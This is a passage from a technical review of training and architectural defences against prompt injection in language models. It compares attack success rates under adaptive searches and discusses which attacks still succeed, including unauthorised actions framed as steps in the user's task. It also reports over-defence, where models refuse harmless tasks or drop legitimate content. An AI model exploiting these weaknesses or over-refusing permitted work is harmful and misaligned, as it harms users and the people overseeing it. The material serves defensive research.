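A developer looking only at the ASR would have seen nothing wrong with the model in the middle column and might have preferred it. Moving the attacks would not have exposed the shortcut either. The SEP test tries each injection in six forms, some of them before the data, and counts the attack as successful if any form works. The model trained with injections only at the end still had an ASR of 4.0 per cent. Jia and Liang's question-answering model lost most of its protection when the distractor moved to the beginning, but here the shortcut mainly caused over-defence. Finding it required testing the model with a trusted instruction in the position where the training attacks had always appeared.

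### How much the change of position explains

Only part of the rise from 15.5 to 84.5 per cent is restored performance, because the undefended model scored 59.8 per cent. Chen and colleagues found in the logs that the defended model no longer made two kinds of error, failing to issue a usable tool call and repeating the same calls in a loop. They do not know why. The same training reduced AgentDojo utility in three other models by 1.0 to 2.1 points, so the extra gain seems specific to this Llama model.

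Varying the position alone was also not enough. SecAlign took its training responses from a dataset written by text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. For *Meta-SecAlign*, the undefended model wrote its own. Its answer to the clean input was used as the desirable response, and its answer to the injected instruction alone as the undesirable one. The table gives the percentage of AgentDojo tasks completed with each combination.

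| Injection position | Responses by text-davinci-003 | Responses by the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Always last | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Varied | 15.5 | 84.5 |

Each change alone let the model complete nine more tasks, while both together let it complete 76 more, so the position shortcut was evidently one of at least two obstacles. Chen and colleagues suggest that responses from another model shift the defended model towards the other model's style, which is unrelated to security.

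Using better responses from a different model did not solve the problem. With responses from GPT-5, AgentDojo utility was 57.7 per cent, but the ASR on SEP rose from 4.0 to 36.2 per cent. The undesirable response may have to be one that the model itself would give, because making the model less likely to follow an injection in GPT-5's style may do little to stop it from following one in its own style.

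### Evidence that the model learned more than templates

The 19,157 training examples for *Meta-SecAlign* include no agent tasks, but the protection carried over to agents. On WASP, injections diverted the undefended model at some point in 17 of 84 cases and the defended model in one. The AgentDojo and InjecAgent results were obtained with a reminder that repeats the user's task after the tool's output. Without it, fine-tuning still cut the ASR from 23.0 to 2.3 per cent on AgentDojo and from 86.0 to 2.1 per cent on InjecAgent, so the reminder accounts for little of the difference between the models.

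The AgentDojo results are also evidence against the model having simply learned to follow the first instruction and ignore the rest, a rule that would work on the training data. In AgentDojo, the system prompt's rules come first, yet the defended model went on to do what the user asked. But the trusted instruction precedes the untrusted text in every training example, so the model may still rely partly on that order. Testers could check this by placing a document with an injection before the user's only instruction.

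Low attack success rates on agent tasks are stronger evidence of role separation when the rate is also low on SEP, whose injected requests are all different and harmless. GPT-5's rate was only 0.2 per cent on AgentDojo but 52.6 per cent on SEP. It may be recognising harmful actions more than untrusted sources, though OpenAI's system may also include defences outside the model. Meta-SecAlign had low rates on both, which fits role separation better.

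Chen and colleagues tested injections in the middle of documents, a position absent from their training data. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to insert two to ten versions of the same instruction into each of about 11,000 news articles, wording each version to suit the surrounding text. The attack success rate was 52.9 per cent for undefended Llama-3.3-70B and 0.0 per cent for the defended model.

The model had therefore learned to do more than ignore the two ends of the data. However, every injection again asked for the same word, and an attack counted as successful only if the response began with that word. Chen and colleagues do not report this test for the model trained with injections always placed last. That model had also resisted attacks placed before the data, so it might have scored well here too, and the change of position may not explain the result.

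Their most informative test for over-defence used 804 imperative sentences. Each sentence was all of the untrusted data, and the trusted instruction was to rewrite it more clearly. A model fails if it obeys the sentence or refuses to process it. As judged by Claude Opus 4.6, the undefended model rewrote 19.8 per cent of the sentences correctly and the defended model 78.9 per cent.

This is hard to explain if the defence only suppresses anything that looks like an instruction. The defended model still got about 170 sentences wrong. Chen and colleagues do not report how many of these it obeyed and how many it ignored, which would show whether blocking or over-defence was the larger remaining problem.

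### Adaptive attacks on Meta-SecAlign

The GCG search provides the strongest evidence that the shortcut survives in some form. Chen and colleagues ran it on 208 cases, with up to 256,000 candidate texts for each.

| Model | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% | 28.8% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

On the same 208 cases and with the same goal, hand-written attacks had succeeded once against the defended 70B model, while attacks found by the search succeeded 98 times. Text in the untrusted part can still determine which instruction the model follows, so the training did not remove the shortcut. This does not necessarily mean that the model only recognises templates.

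SecAlign also did worse than in its original evaluation, where the rates were 1 and 8 per cent. This is not a failed replication, because the models and prompt formats differ, but the earlier conclusion about unknown attacks was too general. Meta-SecAlign beat SecAlign on the 70B model by 14 cases out of 208, which could be due to chance.

GCG needs access to the model's parameters, which most attackers of commercial systems do not have. But anyone can download Meta-SecAlign's parameters. *Meta-SecAlign* acknowledges that the model is also vulnerable to other kinds of search and states that prompt injection is not solved. *LocalAlign* (2026) calls Meta-SecAlign the state-of-the-art fine-tuning defence, but trains on newly generated attacks instead of fixed templates.

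### Diverse attacks and written reasoning

Training data can also go beyond a few templates by varying what the injections ask for and where they appear. *Know Thy Enemy* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called InstruCoT. GPT-4.1 wrote injected instructions that divert the model from its task, extract private information or request harmful output. The diversions range from requests close to the system prompt's subject to entirely unrelated ones, which addresses the off-topic cue in StruQ's training data. The injections appear in the user's text, in outside data, in both, or in an otherwise empty prompt. Of the 74,810 examples, 32,457 contain no attack.

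Each training response begins with written reasoning in which the model lists every instruction it finds, decides whether each one conflicts with the system prompt, and states which to follow. This changes the intended cue from an instruction's source to its compatibility with the system prompt. The two cues can lead to different decisions about the same instruction. In the CV-scoring example, a hidden line that asks for a high score concerns the task the system prompt describes, so a model might judge it compatible even though the candidate had no right to give it.

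Chang and colleagues tested InstruCoT and the Meta-SecAlign recipe on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Averaged over ten attack templates that try to divert the model from its task, InstruCoT resisted 93.4 per cent of indirect injections and Meta-SecAlign 85.9 per cent. For direct injections, the averages were 91.5 per cent for InstruCoT and 51.0 per cent for Meta-SecAlign, but this comparison is unfair to Meta-SecAlign because it treats the user as trusted.

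Meta-SecAlign's results on individual templates still show how the model handles attack-like text in a trusted role. The table gives the percentage of attacks resisted.

| Template | Direct, undefended | Direct, Meta-SecAlign | Indirect, undefended | Indirect, Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain injection at the end | 17.0 | 75.7 | 25.6 | 79.5 |
| Plain injection at both ends | 1.1 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 81.0 |
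| Control characters | 25.3 | 9.7 | 22.5 | 88.5 |
| Fake response | 5.8 | 82.7 | 6.4 | 92.3 |
| Gradual change of topic | 10.7 | 32.4 | 11.6 | 71.0 |

The training raised resistance to direct attacks from 5.8 to 82.7 per cent for a fake response in the user's message, and from 17.0 to 75.7 per cent for a plain injection at the end. It should have had little effect on these attacks if the model judged text by role alone. Both templates were in the training data, and the model seems to have learned to distrust them partly for their form, wherever they appear.

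Role clearly matters as well. The model resisted control-character attacks 88.5 per cent of the time when they appeared in outside data, but only 9.7 per cent of the time when they appeared in the user's message. The direct and indirect tests used different prompts, so the size of this difference is approximate. As in the test on GPT-3.5, the instructions in direct attacks also conflict with others of equal standing, so following the original one is not necessarily a mistake. But that conflict would not explain why resistance varied so much between templates.

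Among indirect attacks, Meta-SecAlign did worst when the text led gradually from the original topic to the injected instruction. StruQ also did badly against injections related to the task. Both defences train on injections taken from unrelated examples, so the models may rely on irrelevance to recognise an injection, a shortcut that varying the injection's position would not remove.

InstruCoT's advantage does not come from diverse data alone. When Chang and colleagues trained models on the same examples without the written reasoning, the models resisted only 60.1 per cent of indirect injections, fewer than models trained on Meta-SecAlign's simpler templates. The reasoning evidently helped the models apply what they learned from the examples, though it requires them to generate extra text before every answer. The tests use different instructions from the training data but the same three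 categories of threat, and they include no search for attacks that work against the finished model. StruQ and SecAlign also had low attack success rates on fixed attacks, but those rates rose sharply under such searches. InstruCoT's results therefore show only that it blocks attacks similar to those in training, not that it removes the shortcut.

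## Training against attacks generated anew

StruQ, SecAlign and InstruCoT all train on attacks written in advance, while adversarial training uses attacks generated against the current model. It may remove the shortcut, or it may only block a much wider range of attacks.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary augmentation minimises the average loss over randomly drawn alterations. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss on the worst alteration of each example:

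minimise over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ max_{a ∈ A} ℓ(θ; xᵢ ⊕ a, yᵢ)

A is the set of permitted attacks, xᵢ ⊕ a is the input with attack a inserted, and yᵢ is the response the model should give despite the attack. Developers approximate the maximum by searching for new attacks as they update the model.

A model with near-zero loss would resist every possible injection if A contained them all and the search always found the worst one. Real searches cover only some injections and can miss the worst. The objective also includes only attacked inputs, so it doesn't penalise over-defence unless the developer adds harmless lookalikes.

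Researchers first developed adversarial training for image classifiers. Its protection there can be narrow, as Rusak and colleagues found when they tested an adversarially trained network on foggy pictures. Searching for attacks takes much less computation for images than for text, because the search can adjust pixel values gradually in whichever direction increases the loss. Text consists of separate tokens, so a gradient-based search has to try many substitutions at each step. *LocalAlign* estimates that generating training attacks with GCG would take about 32,000 GPU-hours, roughly 6,400 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, which takes 2.5 hours on two GPUs.

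### Unwanted answers close to the right one

LocalAlign avoids the search by making the unwanted answer harder to tell from the right one. In one example, the trusted instruction is a true-or-false question about a weather forecast, and the right answer is "True". An injection of the kind used to train Meta-SecAlign might be a multiplication problem with the answer "98". LocalAlign's injection is a question about whether the forecast suggests rain, and the answer is "False". The model can't reject this injection for being off topic, as StruQ and Meta-SecAlign may have taught models to do.

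Training begins with the Meta-SecAlign recipe. A language model then writes one new injection for each example. The injection must pose a similar task on the same data but have a different answer. A second round of preference optimisation gives more weight to examples where the model being trained still assigns the unwanted answer nearly as much probability as the right one. This only approximates adversarial training, because the injections are never revised against the updated model.

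The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B on datasets that were not used in training. The first four rows use hand-written attacks, and the fifth uses those attacks adapted to the model's own delimiters.

| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | LocalAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 74.0 | 44.0 | 8.0 |
| Qasper (questions on scientific papers) | 83.0 | 45.0 | 7.0 |
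| InjecAgent | 81.1 | 13.5 | 0.0 |
| MMLU | 90.4 | 8.2 | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA, adapted attack | 78.0 | 55.0 | 23.0 |

When the researchers went back to Meta-SecAlign's kind of injection for the second round, the attack success rate rose from 8 to 24 per cent on HotpotQA and from 0 to 21.5 per cent on InjecAgent. The improvement therefore came largely from the new injections, not just from additional training.

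A stronger test used PISmith, which trains a separate language model by reinforcement learning to attack a specific defended model. Its attacks succeeded 97.0 per cent of the time against undefended models, 65.0 per cent against Meta-SecAlign and 25.5 per cent against LocalAlign, averaged over HotpotQA and Qasper. LocalAlign resists many attacks that were not among its training examples, but an attacker that adapts to it still sometimes succeeds.

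Utility also fell by more than the 2 points that *LocalAlign* reports as the maximum loss, because the paper measures that loss against Meta-SecAlign, which had already lost some utility. Llama's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 80.3 per cent without any defence to 73.9 per cent. Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 56.7 to 49.4 per cent.

### Searching again at every step

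*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) generates new attacks against the model as it trains. It starts from the same 19,157 training examples as *Meta-SecAlign*, which also had Chen as lead author. For each example, a language model proposes eight injections, the model in training responds to them, and a third model judges how far each response followed the injection. The best injection and the judge's comments guide the next round. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the most successful injection goes into the training batch. Training Llama-3.1-8B this way took 18 hours on 16 GPUs.

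Chen and colleagues also change the loss. In the DPO loss behind SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign, the undefended model, π_ref, receives the same attacked input as the model in training, π_θ. This keeps the trained model close to one that follows the injection. SecPO gives the undefended model the clean input instead:

L = −log σ( β [ log( π_θ(y_w | x_inj) / π_ref(y_w | x_clean) ) − log( π_θ(y_l | x_inj) / π_ref(y_l | x_clean) ) ] )

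As before, y_w is the desirable response and y_l is the undesirable one. The bracket is now zero when the trained model prefers y_w to y_l as strongly with the injection as the undefended model does without it. Under DPO, the bracket is zero before training begins.

For a single example, both losses push the parameters in the same direction, but SecPO pushes harder when the injection strongly influenced the undefended model. Suppose an injection shifts that model's log-odds by 50 towards the undesirable response, and β is 0.1, as in the experiments. At the start of training, SecPO's push is about twice as strong as DPO's. By the time DPO's bracket has reached 50, SecPO's push is about 75 times as strong, because DPO has almost stopped learning from the example.

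The table shows how much the new attacks and the new loss each contributed. All figures are ASRs on the SEP examples, in per cent. The two searches had up to 800 attempts per case and PISmith had 10. The attacker succeeds on a case if any attempt works.

| Model and attack | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | New attacks, DPO loss | New attacks, SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, genetic search | 100.0 | 89.1 | 29.2 | 12.3 |
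| Llama-3.1-8B, tree search | 100.0 | 84.6 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 98.7 | 95.1 | 23.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, genetic search | 100.0 | 93.7 | 60.9 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, tree search | 100.0 | 90.1 | 46.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith | 98.1 | 94.0 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

Training used none of the three attacks, though the two searches, like the one used in training, have a language model rewrite injections in response to feedback. Average utility on six benchmarks hardly changed, rising from 46.9 to 47.5 per cent for Llama and from 88.9 to 89.1 per cent for Qwen.

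The protection also carried over to agents, although the training data contained no agent tasks. On 80 AgentDojo cases, the genetic search succeeded 81.3 per cent of the time against undefended Qwen, 78.8 per cent against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8 per cent against SecPO. On DTaP-Bench, a set of 1,838 agent cases with strong fixed attacks, the attack success rates were 50.8, 45.9 and 7.6 per cent, respectively.

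A test with images gives better evidence that the model learned something more general than the wording of its training attacks. An adaptive attack placed instructions inside images, which the training data did not contain. With up to 1,600 attempts per case, it succeeded in 77 to 100 per cent of cases against Meta-SecAlign, depending on the attacker's goal, but in none against SecPO. A model that only recognised familiar phrases or positions in a text would be unlikely to do this well.

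### Whether the attacks have to be new

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen on a fixed list of injections saved from the Llama run, without running the search against Qwen itself. The average ASR over the three attacks was 9.2 per cent for Qwen and 10.5 per cent for Llama, so training on a fixed list of strong attacks can apparently work as well as training on attacks generated against the model itself. But Qwen is larger and newer, so training Llama again on its own saved list would be a fairer comparison.

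A second experiment isolates the quality of the attacks. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, train on simple injections much like those used for Meta-SecAlign, but the model writes a new response to each one during training. A frozen copy of the original model sees the clean input and scores every token z_t of that response:

A_t = log π_ref(z_t | x_clean, z_<t) − log π_θ(z_t | x_inj, z_<t)

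z_<t is the sequence of tokens already written. Training raises the token's probability if A_t is positive and lowers it if A_t is negative. Scoring each token separately helps when a response completes the user's task and then follows the injected instruction, because the two parts receive different scores, whereas preference pairs only allow the response to be rated as a whole.

With this method, the ASR of PISmith on Qwen3.6-27B fell to 9.0 per cent, compared with 94.0 per cent for Meta-SecAlign. Average utility on seven benchmarks stayed at 88.1 per cent. The gain was much smaller on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, where the ASR was 4.7 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent for Meta-SecAlign, a difference of about seven of 949 cases.

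Chen and colleagues, who include Peng, then tested SecOPD with the genetic search, which succeeded 86.7 per cent of the time. The two attacks had been almost equally successful against Meta-SecAlign, at 94.0 and 93.7 per cent. The genetic search had many more attempts per case, which may explain part of its greater success against SecOPD. Even so, a developer who had tested only with PISmith would have greatly overestimated the protection, and might have concluded that simple attacks are sufficient with the right training signal.

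Chen and colleagues repeated the SecOPD training with their saved injections in place of the simple ones and left everything else the same. The ASR of the genetic search fell from 86.7 to 34.4 per cent, and that of PISmith from 9.0 to 0.4 per cent. On DTaP-Bench, the ASR fell from 48.4 to 15.5 per cent. Stronger training attacks improve protection, even when generated against another model. These experiments don't show how much more a developer would gain by repeating the search as the model changes.

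### What counts as the right response

LocalAlign, SecPO and SecOPD all teach the model to respond as though the injected text were absent. This differs from role separation when the user's task concerns the whole text. Suppose a user asks for a translation of an email that contains an injected command. A model that separates roles would translate the command too, but these methods train the model to leave it out. A model could therefore meet the training objective perfectly and still be over-defensive.

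Chen and colleagues distinguish between disregarding injected content and processing it as data without obeying it, and say that their training aims at the first. Some evidence suggests that SecPO does not make the model disregard untrusted data in general. On AgentDyn, where agents must change their plans in response to what they read, the defended Qwen completed 43 of 60 tasks, the same number as the undefended model. A test that asks the model to translate or edit text containing harmless commands would address over-defence more directly.

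Peng and colleagues mention another side effect. The model learns to reason as if there were no injection, so its written reasoning does not mention the attack. A monitor that checks the reasoning for signs of an attack might therefore find fewer.

### OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy training

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes adversarial training at OpenAI. The model learns to prioritize system messages, then developer, user and tool messages, in that order. Each training task has a high-priority instruction, such as to answer in a particular format or keep a number secret, and a blank space for a lower-priority message. An attacker model writes that message, tests it on the current version of the defended model and revises it within a fixed number of attempts. A short program then checks whether the defended model's response obeyed the high-priority instruction.

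The researchers expected the model to learn shortcuts, such as refusing whenever a password comes up. They therefore added tasks in which a request looks forbidden but is allowed, for example because the system message includes a password labeled as not confidential. The model then can't tell from the wording of a request whether to refuse it and has to check the higher-priority message.

Leaving these tasks out would have slightly raised average robustness (the share of conflicts in which the model obeyed the higher-priority instruction), from 94.1 to 95.7 per cent. But it would have lowered the score for handling permitted requests from 95.0 to 83.1 per cent, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations from 77.3 to 61.3 per cent.

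The table compares GPT-5-Mini before and after training. All figures are percentages. The first four rows show correct behaviour, so higher is better.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness, 16 benchmarks | 84.1 | 94.1 |
| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 44 | 100 |
| CyberSecEval 2 | 88 | 91 |
| Permitted requests, TensorTrust | 91 | 90 |
| Wins against an older model in ordinary chat | 71 | 66 |
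| Tasks broken by human attackers | 36.2 | 11.7 |

Several of these tests used unfamiliar tasks or attacks, so the model had learned more than how to handle its training examples. The perfect score on the internal test covers only a fixed set of attacks. The human attackers could refine their attacks, and OpenAI paid them a bonus for success. They broke 11.7 per cent of the tasks, although these were of the same types as in training. A monitor that checked the model's responses reduced this to 7.1 per cent.

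Guo and colleagues also froze the defended model and trained an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate started low and rose gradually during training, so the defended model still had weaknesses that its own training had not exposed.

### What developers report about current models

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a commercial model resists new attacks or only those its developer has already found. Chen and colleagues note that the companies keep most of their large-scale training recipes secret, and without knowing the training attacks, outsiders can't be sure that a test attack is new to the model. They cite 2026 posts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that report substantial progress, but do not consider prompt injection solved.

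In their own evaluation on DTaP-Bench, attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded 20.8 per cent of the time. They also quote the benchmark developers' figure of 8.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Both rates are well above zero, but they can't be used to judge which model is safer because the two ran in different agent software.

Chen and colleagues also report signs of over-defence in some commercial models. Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0 per cent of AgentDyn tasks, compared with 83.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. After inspecting the results, the researchers attribute much of Opus 5's shortfall to refusing harmless tasks.

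### Whether continual repair is enough

Developers can keep searching for attacks and retraining on whatever they find. The argument for relying on this is that attackers have limited time and money, so an incomplete defence can still be useful. SecPO raised the average cost of a successful attack on AgentDojo from $5.92 to $34.90. Reusing the saved injections also means repairs take less compute, since training Qwen on them took 7 hours on eight GPUs. Other safeguards can catch some of the remaining attacks, as OpenAI's monitor did.

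Chen and colleagues add that defenders might keep an advantage if the most capable models refused to help attackers but still generated training attacks for defenders. They found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refused to help, while several Chinese models did not refuse. The advantage would therefore last only while the models available to attackers were much less capable.

A repaired model may still have the shortcut, because any search for attacks can miss some. Nasr and colleagues defeated twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, and SecOPD's results show that two searches can differ greatly on the same model. Retraining could also narrow a shortcut to cases that the search misses, as sometimes happens with planted backdoors.

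The attacks that still work provide more direct evidence. Chen and colleagues examined 147 successful attacks on SecPO and found that many presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP-Bench, the agent also completed the user's task. The model has become much better at rejecting a competing task, but it can still follow instructions in untrusted text that appear to serve the user's task.

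After SecPO training, injections closely related to the user's task still succeed more often than others. The attack success rate was 12.3 per cent on the 481 DTaP-Bench cases with closely related injections and, by subtraction, about 6 per cent on the rest. For the undefended model, the rates were 58.8 and about 48 per cent. Training made both kinds of attack much less successful, but closely related injections now succeed about twice as often as the others. If the model decided by role alone, this difference should have disappeared.

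Even perfect role separation would not stop attacks that use false information instead of instructions, such as a made-up bug report that leads an agent to install a harmful package. On three datasets of false evidence, *LocalAlign* reports average attack success rates of 60.0 per cent for the undefended model and 52.6 per cent for its own model. Continual repair against injected instructions can't be expected to solve this problem, because the model is already using the text as data, as it should.

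Whether the repair is adequate therefore depends on what a successful attack could do. An ASR of 8.8 per cent after 800 attempts may be acceptable for an agent that drafts summaries for someone to check, but hardly for one that can make payments without approval. The evidence does not show that the shortcut is gone in either case. Chen and colleagues have released defended and undefended versions of the same models, so other researchers could test whether the defence removed the shortcut by moving harmless instructions between the trusted and untrusted roles and comparing how each version responds.

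## Marking the source of text inside the model

Besides adding training examples, developers can change the input so that the intended cue is easier to use. In an ordinary chat template, only a few delimiter tokens show who wrote a passage. Wang and colleagues suspect that this signal is too weak, so models learn to rely on wording or position instead. In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add that the signal probably fades in long inputs, such as a novel to be summarised. Both groups propose marking every token with its source.

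A stronger signal might help because, in Alavi's linear analysis, gradient descent tends to give more weight to cues with a larger signal. In a simplified case where role and one shortcut both predict the right response perfectly in training, each cue's weight is proportional to its signal, so its influence on the decision (weight times signal) is proportional to the square of its signal. If the shortcut's signal is twice role's, the shortcut has four times the influence and determines the response when the two conflict. If a marker then triples role's signal, role has more influence, by 9 to 4. The shortcut still has some influence because nothing in the training data penalises its use.

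### A gap between system and user positions

Wang and colleagues propose position-enhanced fine-tuning, which leaves a gap in the position IDs between the system and user text. If the last system token has position k, the first user token gets k + 1 + d instead of k + 1. Numbering then continues as usual, so the tokens keep their order within each role. The table shows this for the system prompt "Extract verbs from input" and a user message that begins with "Translate", with d = 512.

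| Part of the prompt | Ordinary positions | Positions with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Start-of-text token and system header | 0–3 | 0–3 |
| "Extract verbs from input" | 4–7 | 4–7 |
| End-of-turn token | 8 | 8 |
| User header | 9–11 | 521–523 |
| "Translate" | 12 | 524 |

The words "input" and "Translate" are five positions apart in the ordinary numbering and 517 apart with the gap. An attacker can't close the gap by imitating delimiters, because the software that runs the model assigns the position numbers.

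Wang and colleagues tried five gaps between 64 and 1,024. Validation loss was lowest at a gap of 512 for Llama and 256 for Gemma. The next table gives the percentage of attacks that Llama handled correctly. The first three columns of results are for models trained without the swapped examples, and the last is for ordinary fine-tuning with them.

| Attacks | Ordinary fine-tuning | Delimiter tokens also trained | Position gap | Swapped examples, no gap |
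|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 90 | 93 | 85 | 94 |
| Gandalf Ignore | 86 | 89 | 94 | 94 |
| TensorTrust extraction | 33 | 35 | 62 | 96 |
| TensorTrust hijacking | 33 | 32 | 37 | 72 |

The gap nearly doubled the score on TensorTrust extraction. The hijacking score rose by about 20 attacks out of 500, and the Gandalf Summarization score fell by about six out of 114, so both changes could be due to chance. For Gemma, the gap raised the extraction score from 70 to 92 per cent and the hijacking score from 37 to 50 per cent. Training the delimiter tokens made little difference to either model.

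The swapped examples alone did at least as well as the gap on all four tests, and far better on the two TensorTrust collections, so these figures aren't evidence that a marker works better than augmentation. The gap's advantage is that Wang and colleagues could have used it without knowing that the model relied on task type.

The marker's advantage is clearer in the insertion tests that exposed the start-of-text shortcut. Among models trained with the swapped examples, those with a gap of 256 or 512 did better than every alternative on all the attack collections, for both Llama and Gemma. They did better even than the model trained on extra prompts with general sentences inserted, although only that model had trained on inputs much like the test.

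However, the gap may have made the old shortcut more accurate instead of removing it. The gap moves all user text at least 256 or 512 positions further from the start. A model that prioritizes text near the start would handle a few inserted sentences correctly, because the key instruction would still be much nearer the start than the user's text. A better test would use a system prompt of several thousand tokens with the key instruction at the end. A model that had learned to distinguish roles would follow that instruction, while one that relied on distance might not.

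The gap had little effect on normal task performance. Llama's accuracy at checking passwords was 98 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning, 97 per cent with a gap of 256 and 96 per cent with a gap of 512.

### Changing the embedding of each token

Before any other processing, a language model turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The word "translate" normally has the same embedding in a system prompt as in a web page. Wu and colleagues add a second list that depends on the source:

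input for token m = E_tok[x_m] + E_seg[h_m]

Here x_m is the token and h_m is its source, which can be the system, the user, outside data or the model's own output. Fine-tuning trains the source vectors, E_seg, along with the model's other parameters.

Wu and colleagues tested these role embeddings on Llama-2-13B with two kinds of training data, one without attacks and one with injections like those in StruQ. The table gives the average percentage of attacks resisted over four templates. The training injections came at the end of the data, so attacks at both ends are less like the training examples.

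| Training data | End, delimiters only | End, role embeddings | Both ends, delimiters only | Both ends, role embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 50.6 | 66.4 | 50.7 | 61.1 |
| Attacks included | 99.2 | 99.8 | 82.9 | 90.3 |

When the attack appeared at both ends, role embeddings alone raised resistance by 10 points, training on attacks alone raised it by 32, and the combination raised it by almost 40. Role embeddings therefore helped with or without attacks in the training data, but training on attacks helped more. Even with both, resistance fell from 99.8 to 90.3 per cent when the attacks also appeared at the beginning. The change of position would not have affected a model that judged text only by its marked source.

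*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed rotation instead of a learned vector. It splits each data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a), so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The new embedding has the same length as the old one and is at right angles to it. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings.

They fine-tuned six pretrained models on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples that contained no attacks. On the separation test, which moves the same harmless request between the instruction and the data, the rotation raised scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points compared with models that had only delimiters and an explanatory prompt. Utility was mostly unchanged. But Mistral, which had the largest gain, also carried out fewer of the requests it should have, so part of its gain may come from ignoring requests in general.

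The average attack success rate (ASR) also fell, from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent on the injections that StruQ uses and from 45 to 36 per cent on the less familiar version with attacks at both ends. The change varied widely between models. On the less familiar version, the rate fell from 45.3 to 7.6 per cent for Qwen3 and from 24.3 to 10.8 per cent for Mistral. It changed by no more than 5 points for the other four models, and rose for one of them.

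In the same experiments, Wu and colleagues' role embeddings barely helped. On Llama-2-13B, which Wu and colleagues had also used, the ASR for attacks at the end of the data was 45.3 per cent without role embeddings and 44.2 per cent with them. Wu and colleagues had found a difference of nearly 16 points after training without attacks. The two groups used different prompts and different cleaned versions of the same instruction dataset, so the benefit of a learned marker may depend on such details.

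Zverev and colleagues trained probes to tell instruction tokens from data tokens at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and their results suggest a possible explanation. The probes were perfectly accurate at the input whether role embeddings or a rotation marked the source. In later layers, accuracy with role embeddings fell to about the level of a model with only delimiters, while accuracy with the rotation stayed higher. Marking the source at the input evidently doesn't ensure that the model preserves that information.

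Zverev and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the marker. They kept the text of an injected request unchanged but gave its tokens instruction embeddings instead of data embeddings. The model then carried out the request almost twice as often. Because only the marker changed, this is direct evidence that the model's decisions depend on it. Some requests succeeded even with the data marker, so other cues also influenced the model.

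### Limiting attention to untrusted text

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, propose the Provenance-Aware Transformer, which adds source labels to the embeddings and also limits what the model can do with untrusted text. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. Each earlier token j gets a score, and tokens with higher scores contribute more to the processing of token i:

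score(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d_k + B(r_i, r_j)

The first term depends on vectors computed from the two tokens and their context, each with d_k entries. The second depends only on the tokens' sources, r_i and r_j. B starts at a large negative number when the user's text or the model's own output would draw on untrusted text, and at zero otherwise. A value of −10, for example, would make an untrusted token's contribution about 22,000 times smaller than that of a trusted token with the same first term.

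Zhang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.0 per cent on three test sets outside the training distribution for Llama-3-8B trained with the marker. The same model fine-tuned on the same data without the marker had rates of 2.3, 8.6 and 0.3 per cent. The gap was wider for Mistral, whose rate on one set was 17.8 per cent without the marker and 0.03 per cent with it. So adding the marker worked better than augmentation alone. But the attacks were fixed, and SecAlign also reached 0.0 per cent on two of the three sets. Some of the attack patterns used in training also came from the same benchmark as one of the test sets.

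When Zhang and colleagues set B to zero in the fine-tuned Llama model, the ASR rose to between 68 and 90 per cent across their four test sets, compared with 17 to 33 per cent for the original model. Fine-tuning had increased the model's tendency to follow injected instructions, and only the limit on attention kept that tendency from affecting its responses.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method also suppresses legitimate content that carries the untrusted label. In their training data, they give that label only to the injected sentence and treat the document around it as permitted content. A recruitment tool cannot identify which line of a CV is the injection, so it would have to label the whole CV as untrusted, and the model could then hardly use it. They suggest finer categories.

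This is a severe form of over-defence, and the paper's utility test would hardly detect it, because the test uses open-ended instructions rather than tasks based on untrusted documents. On that test, the defended Llama's answers were preferred to the original model's 48.8 per cent of the time, close to parity.

### Role swaps and adaptive attacks

Wang and colleagues point out that Wu and colleagues evaluated role embeddings only with the usual attacks, which can't establish role separation. *ASIDE* later supplied the missing separation tests. The table shows which markers have been tested with a role swap or an attack designed for the defended model.

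| Marker | Role-swap test | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Position gap | None reported | None reported |
| Role embeddings | No consistent gain, according to Zverev and colleagues | Limited robustness, according to Wu and colleagues |
| Rotation | Gains of 12 to 44 points | None in the main evaluation |
| Provenance labels and attention limit | None reported | ASR below 2 per cent in two searches |

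The two searches against the Provenance-Aware Transformer had full access to its parameters. GCG succeeded 50.7 per cent of the time against the undefended model and 1.4 per cent against the defended one. The other search, NeuExe, succeeded 48.4 and 1.6 per cent of the time according to the paper's table, but 47.8 and 0.9 per cent according to its text.

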